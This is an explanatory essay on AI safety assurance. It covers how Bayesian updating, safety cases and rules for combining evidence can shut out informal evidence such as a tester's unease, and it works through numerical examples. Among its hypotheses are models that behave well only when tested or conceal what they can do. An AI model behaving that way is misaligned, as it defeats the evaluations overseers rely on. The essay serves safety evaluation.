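# When a formal framework shuts out useful safety evidence

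## Safety evidence and the frameworks that sort it

Before a company releases an AI model, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. Suppose a model scores well above the company's thresholds on every scored test the company runs. A tester who has worked with a dozen earlier models then spends two days with this one and reports that something is wrong. She cannot name the fault or show a failing test. She can only say that its answers feel evasive in a way that earlier models' answers did not. The people in charge of the release have to decide how much weight to give her report.

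Their task is a case of *assurance*, the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do the same work for reactors, aircraft and medical devices. They draw on several *modes of evidence*, or ways of finding out about a system, such as testing, proof, inspection and field reports. They usually work within a *framework*, a fixed set of rules for what counts as evidence and how it bears on a conclusion. The tester's report is *informal evidence*, information about a system's behaviour that was not produced in the form the framework requires. It is also not *commensurable* with the test scores, because there is no common scale for weighing the two. Turning "something is wrong" into a number that can be compared with a 97 per cent pass rate takes a judgement that cannot be derived from the scores.

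### Three frameworks

Users of Bayesian probability assign a probability to each hypothesis and revise it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence arrives. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) credits the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace with the view that probability theory exists to guide judgement and protect people from illusions. The size of each revision depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives the example of type A blood at a crime scene and a suspect who has type A blood. If half of the possible suspects have type A, a match is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The tester's complaint could be treated the same way if someone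 knew her record. If she complained about 60 per cent of faulty models and 20 per cent of sound ones, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and her complaint would raise a 5 per cent probability of a serious fault to about 14 per cent. The encyclopedia entry notes that such figures are hard to get for most evidence.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do. Computer scientists developed it because testing every possible input can take too long. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Testers therefore check only a sample and may miss faults. A proof covers every case, but it applies only to the system as modelled and the requirements in the specification.

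A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They explain that regulators set goals instead of prescribing detailed standards, and the developer has to argue that its system meets those goals in the setting where it will be used. This avoids imposing rules that fit some systems badly, and it lays out the reasoning, often as a diagram, so that others can challenge it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The method is known to fail when the document only rubber-stamps a decision, which engineers call "paper safety".

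The form of a safety case may encourage people to shut out useful evidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, point out that an assurance case, the wider family to which safety cases belong, starts from one claim and gathers support for it, whereas other kinds of argument compare rival claims. They propose deliberately searching for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. They admit that no list of defeaters is ever complete, so which doubts are considered depends heavily on who can add to the list.

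### Shut out, outranked, averaged away

Evidence can go missing inside a framework without anyone hiding it, and it can do so in three ways.

Safety evidence may be *shut out* because the framework has no place for it. For example, the makers of an infusion pump might prove that it never delivers more than the dose on its display. A nurse then reports that in dim light she confuses the 1 on the display with the 7. Her report doesn't contradict the proof, because the specification covers doses and has no term for legibility. Although the proof is still correct, a patient may receive seven times the dose the nurse intended.

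Evidence may be *outranked*. A release committee reads the testers' notes before every launch, but under its rules the notes count only when the scores don't settle the decision, and the scores almost always settle it. Members can read every note carefully for years without one ever changing a decision. This loss is harder to spot from outside than the nurse's, because the minutes will truthfully show that the committee considered the notes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a roughly similar choice, between good test results and testers' feeling that a model was slightly off.

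The tester's evidence may instead be *averaged away*. Suppose the company gives twenty assessments equal weight and launches any model whose mean score is above 0.90. If nineteen automated tests each give the model 0.96 and the tester gives it 0.20, the mean is 0.922 and the model ships. Even if she had given it zero, the mean would have been 0.912, still above the threshold. Averaging works well when every instrument measures the same thing with some random error, as with twenty thermometers in one bath, but poorly when one instrument measures something the others do not.

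The three cases also need different fixes. The pump's makers need a wider specification, the committee needs another decision rule, and the company with the twenty assessments needs a different calculation. Adding a box for "tester comments" to the release form would not fix any of these problems.

### The principle of total evidence

All three losses violate the requirement of total evidence, a principle Carnap set out in 1950. In the version philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives in *The requirement of total evidence* (2025), people should base their estimate of a hypothesis's probability on all the relevant evidence they have.

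The reason for preferring a probability based on more evidence is less obvious than it seems. In Carnap's account, a probability is always relative to some body of evidence. An observer who knows only that a die is a regular cube is right to give the ace a probability of 1/6, while one who also knows that someone has loaded the die in favour of the ace is right to give it a higher probability. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why the better-informed figure is better if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle back to the Cambridge philosophers of the 1910s and 1920s. The best-known answer is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

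Good's answer appeals to decisions, which Schurz illustrates with an umbrella. In a sunny region it rains on 20 per cent of days. The chance of rain is 95 per cent after the barometer falls and 15 per cent otherwise. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Someone who ignores the barometer can expect 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from carrying the umbrella, so they leave it at home and get 0. Someone who sees the barometer fall can expect 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8 from carrying it. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so checking it every day is worth 2.8/16, or about 0.18 a day, compared with 0 for ignoring it.

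Good proved the general result that, if looking at evidence uses no resources, a coherent decision-maker who looks before choosing never does worse in expectation than one who does not, and does better whenever some possible finding would change the choice. The last condition matters directly to the release committee, because evidence that can never change a decision has an expected value of zero, however carefully people read it.

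The theorem assumes that evidence is free. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1966) raised a more basic objection, that people can rarely say what their total evidence is. Nobody could write down everything they know that bears on how likely an acquaintance is to live another fifteen years, and people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing any evidence. Carnap could have replied that he never meant the requirement to use total evidence as part of logic itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed it in the methodology of induction, among the rules for applying the logic. That reply is fair for a single reasoner but helps less for a company, where the evidence is scattered among hundreds of people, reading it takes time, and some of those people have reasons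 to slant what they report.

### Why an institution may refuse good evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay for general readers, *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), starts with an example. A friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a certain man runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the man, so the remark must be strong evidence, but no court should imprison him based on it.

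Yudkowsky's explanation is that the word "evidence" covers several things. Rational evidence is the widest category. *Rational Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, defines it as any observation whose likelihood differs depending on whether the hypothesis is true. Legal evidence is rational evidence that also meets the courts' standards. Scientific evidence, on Yudkowsky's account, supports generalisations that anyone can check by repeating an experiment. He remarks in the essay that he is wearing white socks as he writes. Readers may believe him, and he could swear to it in court, but the statement is not scientific because nobody can repeat that evening to check it.

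The commissioner's case is more than a point about words because acting on such evidence makes it less reliable over time. Yudkowsky grants that a city which jailed people on a commissioner's word might at first catch many crime bosses and few innocents. But such power attracts corruption, and the real bosses would learn to hide better, so the results would get worse each year. The likelihood ratio of a statement therefore depends partly on its consequences. A tester's private unease is informative in part because nobody gains by faking or suppressing it. Once her word alone can stop a launch worth a lot of money, people have a reason to pressure her, and a rival team has a reason to recruit her.

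What a person should believe is therefore a separate question from what rules an institution should adopt. The legal paper *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake* takes a strong form of this view, arguing that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has no direct bearing on how to design the law of evidence. A release manager can consistently think that the tester is probably right while working under a rule that gives her report no formal weight, and whether that rule is a good one depends on its effects.

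Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought such rules almost always bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have let courts exclude relevant evidence only when it was superfluous or would bring too much delay, expense or vexation. His exceptions are close to the cost condition in Good's theorem, which came about 140 years later. The main modern reply is legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008), which defends rules that exclude whole classes of evidence and suggests that they may have a place outside the law as well. A rule against hearsay (second-hand reports of what someone said out of court) will sometimes exclude a reliable report, but it can still produce fewer mistakes overall if the people who would otherwise decide case by case are bad enough at telling reliable reports from unreliable ones.

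This argument has considerable force when applied to assurance. Motivated reasoning, the habit of favouring evidence for a conclusion one already wants, is an obvious danger in a company with a launch date. If impressions count as evidence, a manager who wants to launch can find a colleague who thinks the model seems fine. Impressions are also noisy, since two testers may disagree about the same model and one tester may change her mind a week later. Outsiders cannot audit impressions either, and the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen objected to hearsay on the similar ground that nobody can test or contradict it. Strict rules may even improve the supply of evidence. One theory in the encyclopedia entry is that lawyers who may not use second-hand reports will find the first-hand witness. Similarly, an engineer whose impression is not accepted as evidence will have to build a test. Ehrenberg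 (2015), in *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge*, adds that admitting hearsay pulls a whole trial towards the laxer standards of everyday belief.

Schauer's argument rests on a large assumption about what would happen with and without the rules, and according to the encyclopedia it has no strong empirical basis. The analogy with courts is also weak, because the rules protect different parties. Excluding hearsay protects the party it would be used against, who in a criminal trial is often a defendant who might go to prison for something he did not do. When a company excludes a tester's complaint, it protects the product, and if the complaint was right, the error harms the users. Most of the arguments for strictness apply most strongly to informal evidence *in favour* of a launch, where the motive to deceive oneself is strongest, so a company could coherently refuse to count good impressions and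 still count bad ones.

The law of hearsay also suggests a less drastic rule than outright exclusion. Two legal writers quoted in the encyclopedia entry remark that "there is no such thing as hearsay evidence, only hearsay uses". Courts bar a hearsay statement as proof of what it asserts, but they may admit it for another purpose, such as showing what a person who heard it believed. Despite his objections, Stephen thought that a policeman preparing a case would be negligent to ignore hearsay. The tester's employer could likewise refuse to treat her unease as proof of a fault but require someone to look for one.

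## What strict Bayesian updating can and cannot take in

Bayesian probability has a reputation for strictness, but its central rule places no restriction on where evidence comes from. The rule is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10 per cent of models like the tester's turn out to be bad, meaning that they misbehave seriously. Her model passes an evaluation that 80 per cent of bad models and 95 per cent of good models pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the probability that the model is bad falls to 8.6 per cent. The drop is small because most bad models pass too. The tester then flags the model, as she does with 50 per cent of bad models and 10 per cent of good ones. Her flag has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability to 31.9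 per cent. If she flagged 40 per cent of good models, the ratio would be only 1.25 and the probability would rise to 10.5 per cent.

The theory can therefore take her unease into account, provided someone knows her record. The calculation also assumes that, among bad models, she is as likely to flag those that passed the evaluation as those that failed it. If she and the evaluation detect the same symptoms, she will catch fewer of the bad models that passed, and her ratio should be lower. Engineers sometimes track these dependencies with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which judgements depend on which.

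Philosophers have found several kinds of evidence that fit the rule less easily than a tester with a known record.

### Evidence already on file

Users have complained for months that a model grows careless in long conversations, and everyone on the team knows it. An engineer then proposes that the model stops following its safety instructions once a conversation passes a certain length. The complaints seem to support her idea. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that strict updating gives such evidence no weight at all. Bayes' theorem sets the new probability of a theory T, given evidence e, at

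P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

The team is already certain of the complaints, so P(e) is 1. P(e | T) is therefore also 1, and updating leaves the probability of T unchanged. Glymour's main example was Einstein's argument in 1915 that general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Physicists found the argument very persuasive, although astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century.

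An obvious reply is to use the probability people would have given the evidence before they knew it, as everyone does with coin tosses. Glymour doubted that this works for science, because there may be no single moment when people learned the evidence. Urbain Le Verrier computed the Mercury anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890, and Eric Doolittle nearly matched Newcomb's value by another method in 1912. A physicist in 1915 who wanted to use her earlier degree of belief would have had to choose which year's belief to use.

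In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys replies that Glymour made an elementary error. In ordinary statistical practice, a likelihood describes how often such data would occur if a hypothesis were true, whether or not anyone has seen the data. The engineer's team can ask how often models with and without the defect she suspects would draw complaints like these. That seems good enough for a release decision, though people who already know about the complaints may exaggerate how predictable they were.

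Glymour had more sympathy for another answer, in which the team updates on its discovery that the engineer's hypothesis would explain the complaints. That discovery is new even though the complaints are old. The philosopher Daniel Garber developed this idea in 1983. However, whether a hypothesis implies a fact is a question of logic, and a perfect Bayesian would already know the answer.

### Learning by thinking

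*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a consequence at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, while real reasoners have to calculate it.

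A team that has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and fixes the random choices the model makes while answering has all the information needed to calculate its answer to any prompt. A perfect Bayesian with that information would already know every answer, so it would learn nothing from running an evaluation.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Very roughly, their criterion is that no trader with limited losses and an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time. If most statements of some kind prove true and the market prices them too low, a trader who spots the pattern can profit by buying shares in them. The prices must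 therefore follow the pattern, often long before anyone proves the individual statements. For example, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for digits of π far beyond what the reasoner can calculate.

They constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. They had collected seventeen properties from the literature that good reasoning about logic might have, some of them incompatible, and their algorithm has twelve. They left unclear whether it lets old evidence support a new theory. They also call it "ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and most of its guarantees hold only in the very long run, so no release committee will use it. But it gives a principled account of how to assign and improve probabilities for conclusions that nobody has yet derived. An engineer does something similar when experience leads them to suspect that a piece of code can fail,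 before they have traced how.

### Evidence that nobody can put into words

The tester's difficulty is more basic than the engineer's. Updating by Bayes' theorem requires a statement of what she observed, and she cannot provide one. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, defended people in her position with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that a recording of Shakespeare is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and thinks the two about equally likely. Within moments of the recording starting, the listener is 90 per cent sure that the voice is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound justified the change, but the listener cannot describe them and would not recognise someone else's correct description. Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in this, since people recognise friends' faces and familiar foods in the same way.

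He proposed a rule for such cases, which he had first motivated with an observation by candlelight, too dim to make anyone certain of what they saw. Let E be the matter on which the experience bears directly. The experience gives E a new probability, and the probability of any other claim H follows from it:

new P(H) = new P(E) × P(H | E) + new P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose E is "this model evades questions" and H is "this model is bad", and that 40 per cent of evasive models are bad, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Before testing, the tester gives E a probability of 10 per cent, so the probability of H is 8.5 per cent. After two days she raises the probability of E to 60 per cent. The probability of H rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 26 per cent, although she has never stated what she noticed.

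The rule holds only if her experience doesn't change the 40 and 5 per cent figures. If the evasions also seemed unusually calculated to her, the chance that an evasive model is bad has risen too, and the formula will understate her concern.

The tester's figure of 60 per cent can also be misread. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) compares Jeffrey's rule with virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which the assessor supplies a likelihood ratio for the unstated observation instead of a final probability. Suppose that the tester's "60 per cent" described only the strength of what she saw, as a ratio of 60 to 40. Combined with her starting figure of 10 per cent, this would raise the probability of evasiveness to just 14 per cent, and the probability of a bad model to 10 per cent instead of 26. In their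 experiments, Munk and colleagues found that misreading uncertain evidence in this way can produce vastly different results. Someone should ask the tester whether her figure already allows for how rare evasive models are.

### Faults nobody has listed

So far the tester's report has concerned faults the team already had in mind. Suppose instead that the team lists three possibilities: the model is sound (85 per cent), it leaks private data (5 per cent), or it gives dangerous instructions (5 per cent). The remaining 5 per cent goes to a catch-all, "something else is wrong". The tester then complains of evasive answers, which she would do 10 per cent of the time under each of the three named hypotheses. Her complaint therefore leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and its effect on the team's overall view depends on how probable the complaint is under the catch-all.

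Nobody knows that figure, because nobody knows what the catch-all contains. If the figure is 10 per cent, the catch-all stays at 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, the catch-all rises to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent it rises to 32 per cent.

Leaving out the catch-all makes the problem worse. In his discussion of old evidence, Glymour showed that people who drop this term while still doubting that their list is complete end up with probabilities that contradict one another. People who really do give it a probability of zero can never raise that probability, whatever the likelihood ratio. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true, a rule he called Cromwell's law. Following this rule leaves room for an unknown fault but gives no guidance on what to expect from one.

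Economists and philosophers have studied how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses fixed and lowers all their probabilities to make room for the new one. If the team adds "the model is concealing what it can do" at 10 per cent, soundness falls from 85 to 76.5 per cent and each of the named faults from 5 to 4.5. The rule does not supply the 10 per cent, and the old odds may also need to change if whatever prompted the new idea bears on them.

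This is the hardest difficulty for assurance, because people often first think of the missing hypothesis in response to a vague complaint.

### Likelihoods nobody can state

Even for familiar faults, the tester's figures of 50 and 10 per cent need a source. Suppose she has worked with twelve models, two bad and ten good, and flagged one of each. That record gives exactly those figures, but one more false alarm would have halved her likelihood ratio and cut the final probability from 31.9 to 19 per cent. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga goes further and holds that likelihoods are often indeterminate.

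A Bayesian need not pretend to have a precise probability for every claim. Jeffrey represented a person's beliefs by the set of all probability functions compatible with the judgements the person is prepared to make. Someone who gives one claim a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8 need not name a probability for both being true, but consistency requires it to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. I. J. Good likewise thought sharp values less fundamental than partially ordered probabilities, where people may judge only that one thing is more likely than another.

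The team might agree that the tester flags between 30 and 70 per cent of bad models and between 5 and 20 per cent of good ones. Her likelihood ratio then lies between 1.5 and 14, and the probability that this model is bad lies between 12 and 57 per cent. A company that holds back any model above 10 per cent would hold this one back. If its limit is 30 per cent, the range includes values on both sides of the limit, so the tester's record is worth investigating before launch. Even if the team can agree only that she flags bad models more often than good ones, it can conclude that the probability is above 8.6 per cent.

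Wide ranges often fail to settle a decision, and people under pressure to launch can then pick whichever end of the range they prefer.

### When listening pays

Good's theorem makes a general case for hearing the tester out. As Torsell recounts, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. The proof turns on a comparison of two quantities:

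deciding first: the largest value, over all acts, of the average payoff across possible findings

looking first: the average, across possible findings, of the largest payoff available after each

Someone who looks first can always ignore the finding and act as they would have anyway, so the second quantity cannot be smaller than the first.

The tester's numbers show the size of the gain. Suppose releasing a good model is worth 1, releasing a bad one −5, and holding a model back 0. Releasing is then better than holding back whenever the probability of a bad model is below one in six. After the evaluation this probability is 8.6 per cent, so releasing is worth 0.49 on average. If the company also listens to the tester, it holds the model back when she flags it. When she doesn't, the probability of a bad model drops to 4.9 per cent and the company releases it. This policy is worth 0.61 on average.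 With the tester who flags 40 per cent of good models, the company would release the model whether or not she flagged it, so listening to her neither helps nor harms.

Good's proof assumes that evidence is free, that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' theorem, and that looking at the evidence does not alter the events on which success depends. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". According to Wheeler, Bayesians usually respond that supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning.

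The assumption most likely to fail in a company is that people update correctly. Suppose a manager mistakes the tester with the high rate of false alarms for the reliable one. He will hold back every model she flags, about 41 per cent of the total, when he should have released every one. The value of his policy falls from 0.49 to 0.33, so he would have done better to ignore her report. This makes precise the earlier argument that exclusionary rules protect institutions from people who misjudge reliability. It also suggests that finding out how often she is right would be an easier remedy than exclusion.

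### One large number

A practical objection to explicit calculation is that a single bad estimate can outweigh everything else people know. Holden Karnofsky made this objection in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He describes sequence thinking as putting all the considerations into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means consulting several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

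Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might bring space colonisation closer. His imagined sequence thinker distrusts the estimate for the space charity and cuts it by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, which divides it by 8,000. The space charity still wins because the calculation includes so many future lives. A cluster thinker would note the result and give it little weight. Karnofsky's main reason for giving it little weight was that one missing or badly estimated factor can make the whole answer to a long calculation wrong.

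The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 automated tests, good models always pass, and each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a bad model. If the tests are independent, a bad model has about a one-in-22,000 chance of passing them all. If the probability that the model is bad starts at 10 per cent, the passes lower it to about one in 200,000. The tester's flag, with its ratio of 5, raises it only to about one in 40,000, which is still too low to worry about.

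But suppose that one bad model in five has a fault that none of the tests can detect. The chance that a bad model passes everything is then at least 20 per cent, however many tests there are. After the 10,000 passes and the tester's flag, the probability that the model is bad is 10 per cent. Both calculations use Bayes' theorem, and they differ only because the earlier one treats the tests as independent. If a Bayesian gives that assumption some chance of being wrong, the large number of passes no longer determines the result.

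Karnofsky (2014) himself made a related reply in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, which presents cluster thinking as an approximation to ideal Bayesian reasoning. In his simplest version, each perspective i gives an estimate eᵢ with uncertainty uᵢ, and its weight in the average is 1/uᵢ². Doubling the uncertainty cuts the weight to a quarter, so a wild guess hardly affects the average, however large the guess is.

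This formula has problems too. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Nick Beckstead considered one model with an estimate of 1,000 and an uncertainty of 10, and another with an estimate of 10,000 and an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives 1,089, even though the second model assigns almost no probability to values near 1,000. Beckstead's first instinct was to treat the models as rival hypotheses and weight each by the probability that it is correct, as in the example of the undetectable faults.

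His other objection concerns safety. Suppose the arguments against an action are that it would be weird, rude and against company policy, and someone can also imagine a way it would cause a nuclear meltdown. The meltdown scenario is the least certain of these considerations but should dominate. A rule that limits uncertain perspectives would limit the tester's vague warning along with the speculative calculation. Karnofsky's distinction therefore protects informal evidence less than it first appears to. It protects familiar kinds, such as expert consensus and track records, better than a lone person's alarm.

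### The theory and the habit

Most of the exclusion comes from the habit of counting only evidence that someone has already quantified. Leaving the tester's report out of the calculation gives the same answer as assigning it a likelihood ratio of 1, which means assuming that she flags good and bad models equally often. A company that leaves the report out as a precaution, without checking her record, is still guessing the likelihood ratio, and probably guessing badly.

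The theory is partly at fault. Glymour objected that Bayesians can fit almost any inference to their scheme by assigning degrees of belief "more or less ad hoc". A manager who wants to launch can do the same by deciding, after the tester complains, that she raises false alarms 40 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem does not rule this out, but writing down her expected error rates before she sees the model would make it harder.

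The main gap in strict Bayesian updating is faults that are not on the team's list of hypotheses. A better record of the tester's hits and false alarms helps with the kinds of faults she has met before, but the team cannot learn from it, or from a wider range of likelihoods, what a new kind of fault would look like. When she reports a problem that no listed hypothesis explains, the team has to extend the list before it can calculate anything useful, and Bayes' theorem has no step for this.

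## Whether unlike kinds of evidence can be combined by rule

When a team cannot state likelihoods even roughly, it may still be able to rank the hypotheses separately for each kind of evidence, by how well they explain the findings. A fixed rule for merging these rankings would let the team combine user reports, inspections and impressions without a common scale.

Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, proved that every rule for combining different kinds of evidence has a flaw. He adapted the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about group decisions, replacing voters with kinds of evidence and candidates with hypotheses. The result holds whenever there are at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses.

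### Three rankings that go round in a circle

Suppose the model passes all its automated tests and the team is considering three hypotheses: the model is safe, it has a fault that appears only in rare situations, or it behaves well only when tested. The model could pass the tests under any of these hypotheses, so the team turns to three other kinds of evidence.

Engineers inspect a model's internal activity and find no sign that it recognises tests. This result would be most likely if the model were safe, nearly as likely if it had a rare fault, and least likely if it behaved well only when tested. A trial with outside users then produces a handful of serious failures. A model with a rare fault would produce about that many, one that behaves well only when tested would probably produce more, and a safe one would produce almost none.

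Finally, the tester finds the model more evasive when her prompts don't look like a test, as she would expect if it behaves well only when tested. A safe model might give her this impression by chance. She ranks the possibility of a rare fault last, because she has tried many unusual situations without finding a failure, and a rare fault would probably have turned up.

| Mode | Best supported | Second | Least supported |
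|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Safe | Rare fault | Good only in tests |
| User trial | Rare fault | Good only in tests | Safe |
| Tester | Good only in tests | Safe | Rare fault |

If the team goes by majority, "safe" beats "rare fault", "rare fault" beats "good only in tests", and "good only in tests" beats "safe", each by two modes to one. Whichever hypothesis the team picks, two of the three modes favour another over it. Stegenga describes this pattern abstractly, as the counterpart of Condorcet's voting paradox.

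### The four conditions

Majority voting is only one rule, and a cleverer one might avoid the circle. The theorem rules out any rule that takes only rankings and meets all of these conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if every mode ranks one hypothesis above another, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two hypotheses depends only on how each mode orders those two.
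- *Ordered output*: whatever rankings go in, an overall ranking comes out, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single mode always decides the overall ranking.

Rules that meet three of the four conditions are easy to find. Majority voting fails only on ordered output. A rule that ranks "rare fault" first whatever the evidence fails only on unanimity.

The Borda count fails only on independence. With three hypotheses, each mode gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. In the example, all three hypotheses tie at 6 points. If the tester then moves "safe" above "good only in tests", with "rare fault" still last, "safe" rises to 7 points and overtakes "rare fault", which stays at 6, even though no mode has changed how it ranks those two against each other.

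The proof shows that if the first three conditions hold, a single mode determines the overall ranking. Suppose every mode ranks some hypothesis H last. By unanimity, H is last overall. Suppose H then moves from last to first in one mode at a time. Once every mode ranks H first, unanimity makes it first overall, so at some point H must leave the bottom of the overall ranking.

H cannot stop in the middle of the overall ranking on its way up. If it did, some hypothesis X would be above it and another, Y, below it. Because every mode ranks H first or last, the modes could all be changed to put Y above X without moving H past either. By independence, X would still be above H and H above Y overall, so X would be above Y, but unanimity would require Y to be above X. H must therefore jump from last to first when one particular mode switches.

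That mode also controls the order of the other hypotheses. Suppose it ranks X above Y, and H is between them in its ranking, at the top in the modes that switched earlier, and at the bottom in the rest. The modes then rank X and H as they did just before the jump, so X is above H overall. They rank H and Y as they did just after it, so H is above Y overall. X is therefore above Y overall, even if every other mode ranks Y above X. The same argument works for each choice of H, and the controlling mode has to be the same each time, because two different ones could produce a cycle.

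In a "dictatorship", one mode of evidence always prevails and the others can at most break its ties. The release committee that consults testers' notes only when the scores leave a decision open follows such a rule. So does anyone who insists on a single framework and treats everything outside it as background. The theorem helps explain the appeal of this policy, since a dictatorial rule is consistent and easy to apply and meets the other three conditions. Stegenga still considers it irrational because it conflicts with the principle of total evidence.

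He is less strict about unanimity. Suppose one doctor tells a hospital's chief of medicine that a patient is getting drug X, which helps such patients, and another says the patient is getting drug Y, which also helps. Each report alone supports survival. If the two drugs are lethal together, the reports jointly support death, and a rule that preserved unanimity would wrongly favor survival. Safety evidence can combine in this way, as when two software changes each pass review but fail together.

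### Lehtinen's reply: keep the strengths

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen thinks the problem comes from throwing information away. In *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* (2013), he gives each mode a score for each hypothesis as well as a ranking. His example uses letters, but its rankings form the same circle as the team's, so his scores can be used for the three hypotheses about the model.

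| Hypothesis | Inspection | User trial | Tester | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Rare fault | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Good only in tests | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

If the modes are equally reliable, "rare fault" wins with 1.9. The rankings hid the reason, which is that the inspection hardly separates a rare fault from safety, while the user trial separates them sharply. Lehtinen then supposes that the third mode proves extremely reliable and the other two unreliable, and weights them 1, 0.1 and 0.1. "Good only in tests" now wins easily with 1.03. (Lehtinen's paper prints 0.1 for the second hypothesis, but its own figures give 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The slip doesn't affect which hypothesis wins.)

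The team can learn something from such a table without exact weights. If the inspection and the user trial each have a weight of 1, "rare fault" ranks first until the tester's weight passes 1.6, and "good only in tests" ranks first after that. "Safe" doesn't rank first at any tester's weight. For it to do so, the inspection would have to count almost five times as much as the user trial, even at the tester's weight most favorable to "safe". A company could therefore decide not to release the model yet without settling how good the tester is.

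Stegenga had anticipated part of this reply. He grants that his theorem doesn't apply where people have absolute measures of support, but he thinks such cases are uncommon in empirical science. Evidence varies in quality, relevance and fit with other findings, and equally rational people weigh these differently. When he read a draft of the reply, he objected that it assumed comparisons between modes that he had argued scientists lack.

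Lehtinen answers that the exact numbers are only a convenience, and that nobody can begin combining evidence without comparing it in some way. The team included the tester's impressions and left out, say, the colour of the office walls, which already gives the impressions a positive weight and the colour a weight of zero. This is a good argument that some comparison is unavoidable, but it doesn't show whether the positive weight should be 0.1 or 1.

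Stegenga concedes in a footnote that his general defence of rankings fails if people can have information stronger than a ranking but weaker than an exact measure. The ranges the team agreed on earlier for the tester's hits and false alarms are information of this kind.

Lehtinen also attacks the independence condition. Stegenga defends it with cases in which someone adds a new hypothesis to the list. For instance, adding a silly theory of the solar system should not change the order of the serious ones. Lehtinen points out that Arrow's condition is different because it concerns a fixed list. In effect, it requires a rule to work from isolated comparisons of pairs. Such a rule cannot take into account that a mode placed a third hypothesis between two others, which may be a sign that the gap between them is wide. The Borda count uses this information, so its failure on independence looks less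 like a defect.

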